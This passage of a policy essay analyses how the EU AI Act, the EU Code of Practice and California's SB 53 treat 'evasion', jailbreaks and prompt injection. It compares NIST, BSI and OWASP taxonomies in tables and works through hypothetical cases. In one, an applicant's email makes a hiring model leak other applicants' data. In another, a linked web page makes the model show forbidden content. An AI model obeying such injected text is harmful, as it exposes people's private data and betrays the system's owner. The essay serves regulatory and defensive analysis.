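"Model evasion" could mean two things. NIST uses it for inputs that make a predictive system give the wrong answer, while the BSI uses it to cover both jailbreaks and prompt injection. The rest of the phrase doesn't show which meaning applies, because it is unclear what counts as a mistake. A model that sends private data to a stranger has plainly done something its owner didn't want. A model that ignores its developer's instructions and writes a poem for a user who asked politely has arguably made a mistake too, but not in the same sense as software that misreads a road sign.

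The reference to third parties makes the choice less important. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV is trying to alter a hiring system's output, and the requirement to resist such attempts applies whatever "evasion" means. The word matters mainly when the attacker has permission to use the system.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley, a law firm, reports that the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

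- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amendments delay only particular obligations and types of system, and that the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 still stands.

The EU delayed the high-risk requirements partly because companies lacked detailed instructions. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, it wanted companies to have the necessary standards, common specifications and guidelines first. But the missing standards concern the high-risk requirements in general, so the delay isn't evidence that the meaning of "evasion" or "prompt injection" held anyone up.

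### The standards that could fill in the details

EU laws often set general requirements and leave the technical details to standards bodies. If the European Commission formally recognises a standard under the AI Act, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method but must then show that it is good enough, so a voluntary standard can determine what most companies test.

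OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a project separate from its Top 10, offers 384 pages of free guidance on AI security. OWASP says the project shaped both ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the AI Act. Some influence is likely because OWASP works on the Exchange with formal standards bodies, but the claim is OWASP's own and doesn't show which definitions those bodies adopted.

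The Exchange lists evasion and prompt injection as separate threats, both of which work through a model's input. This is closer to NIST's division than to the BSI's, in which prompt injection is a kind of evasion. If a European standard followed the Exchange and required measures against both, companies would have to deal with prompt injection, and it would hardly matter whether the word "evasion" in the Act included it. If a standard covered only evasion in NIST's sense, a company could comply with it fully without testing for prompt injection. The company would then learn that this might not be enough only from the general requirement about third parties.

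The three classifications differ as follows.

| Attack | NIST, 2025 | BSI, 2024 | OWASP's AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input fools a classifier | Evasion | Evasion, by perturbation | Evasion |
| User overrides a developer's instruction | Direct prompt injection | Evasion, by prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Stranger's text redirects a model | Indirect prompt injection | Evasion, by indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection |

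A company that sells in both Germany and the United States might have to report the same test under two headings. This is mostly an inconvenience, as long as the company lists the attacks it tried. But if a certificate stated only that a product had passed "evasion testing", a buyer couldn't tell whether the test included malicious emails.

### Rules for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies use to build many different applications. The makers of the most capable ones must carry out "adversarial testing" and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market or society. The term "adversarial" is loose, but the tests must help identify and reduce those risks.

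In July 2025 independent experts working with the European Commission completed a voluntary Code of Practice that these companies can use to show that they comply. Companies that follow its safety and security chapter must make their safeguards robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and attacks that retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Because jailbreaking is only an example, a company that stopped jailbreaks by its own narrow definition but ignored other ways around its safeguards would not meet this requirement.

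The Code also requires companies that sign it to assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; help with serious cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A jailbreak matters under the Code only if it could contribute to one of these or to another systemic risk.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, goes further in regulating by outcome and doesn't use the terms "jailbreak" or "prompt injection". It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which an advanced model could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only certain model behaviors, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish how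 they manage such risks and report certain incidents to the state.

A developer can't avoid these duties by giving an attack a different name. But the names may still appear in the documents that developers publish, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. A developer that relied on NIST's taxonomy would also adopt its definitions, including the inconsistency over case 5. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

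### Three cases under three texts

Applying the texts to cases 1, 4 and 5 shows where a definition could change a duty. Article 15(5) covers only high-risk systems, so suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. In case 1, a recruiter persuades the model to produce forbidden content. In case 4, an applicant's email makes the model send out other applicants' private data. In case 5, a web page the applicant links to makes the model show the recruiter forbidden content. The other two texts concern the underlying model.

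| Case | AI Act, Article 15(5) | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User obtains forbidden content | Depends on the meaning of "mistake" and "evasion" | Covered if the content adds to a systemic risk | A reportable incident only if catastrophic harm follows |
| 4. Email extracts data | Covered, because an outsider alters what the system does | Usually not covered | Usually not reportable |
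| 5. Web page elicits forbidden content | Covered, because an outsider alters the output | Covered if the content adds to a systemic risk | A reportable incident only if catastrophic harm follows |

Article 15(5) covers cases 4 and 5 on either reading of "evasion", because in both an unauthorised outsider exploits a weakness to change what the system does. The company has to take measures appropriate to the risk, but it doesn't have to guarantee that no attack will succeed.

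Case 1 is the doubtful one. The recruiter is allowed to use the system and isn't obviously a third party. If "evasion" has the BSI's meaning, the company should consider measures against such jailbreaks. If it has NIST's meaning, the company could reasonably argue that the paragraph concerns wrong predictions and attacks by outsiders, and that the recruiter's conduct is a matter for its own staff rules. A regulator could reasonably answer that the recruiter has permission to screen applicants but not to get round the model's safeguards, and is unauthorised in that respect.

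The answer may make little difference in practice. The AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk because of what they can do to applicants, and a recruiter who obtains a forbidden recipe doesn't affect any applicant. The answer would matter more if the recruiter got the model to ignore its instructions and reject everyone over 50. That is closer to case 2 than case 1 because the user overrides the developer's rule, but here applicants are harmed. A company that tested only for attacks by strangers would miss this attack. Other parts of the Act and discrimination law could still apply, so the applicants' protection wouldn't depend entirely on the meaning of "evasion".

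The Code and SB 53 give nearly the opposite result, because they address what the most capable models could help someone do on a very large scale. An ordinary theft of applicants' data is far below that level, although it may break data-protection law. A jailbreak that yields real help with a biological weapon is the kind of case the Code addresses, whoever typed the text. Case 5 therefore creates duties under both sets of EU rules, one for the hiring company and the other for the model's maker.

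### Broad wording and precise wording

The main argument for broad wording is that attacks change faster than laws. In 2021, when the standard example of an attack was an altered image, the EU's lawmakers began with a phrase about inputs that cause mistakes. The final text can still cover a malicious email to an AI assistant, which hardly anyone had in mind at the time. More precise terms can become outdated quickly. The BSI replaced its main term within 11 months. NIST stopped treating every jailbreak as an injection after 14 months, so a law that had copied its first definition would then have disagreed with NIST's own guidance.

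The argument against such broad wording is that companies need to know what to do before a regulator examines them. A small software company can't tell from "where appropriate" and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" whether to test role-play, malicious CVs or both. A cautious company may pay for tests it doesn't need, and a careless one can choose the cheapest reading. The EU itself thought companies needed more detail when it postponed the high-risk requirements, which suggests that this problem is real.

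Replacing the broad phrase with a list of named attacks would solve only part of the problem because, as CAISI found, test results also depend on how strong the tester's attacks are. A requirement to test for hijacking would have to specify how strong the attacks should be, how many attempts to make and which harmful actions count. These details belong in a standard, which a standards body can revise without waiting for a legislature.

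A law can be precise about matters that change less often than the names of attacks. Article 15(5) already mentions one of them, the outsider who tries to alter a system's output, which makes cases 4 and 5 fairly easy to decide. Its weakness is that it doesn't mention authorised users. Stating whether companies must also protect a system from its own users would remove more doubt than defining "jailbreak" or "prompt injection", and the law would remain clear on this point if researchers renamed the attacks again.

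Article 15(5) applies to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, so regulators can't yet settle these questions by enforcing it. Until then, the two readings of "evasion" can affect how companies prepare and what standards bodies write, but regulators can't fine a company for choosing the wrong one.
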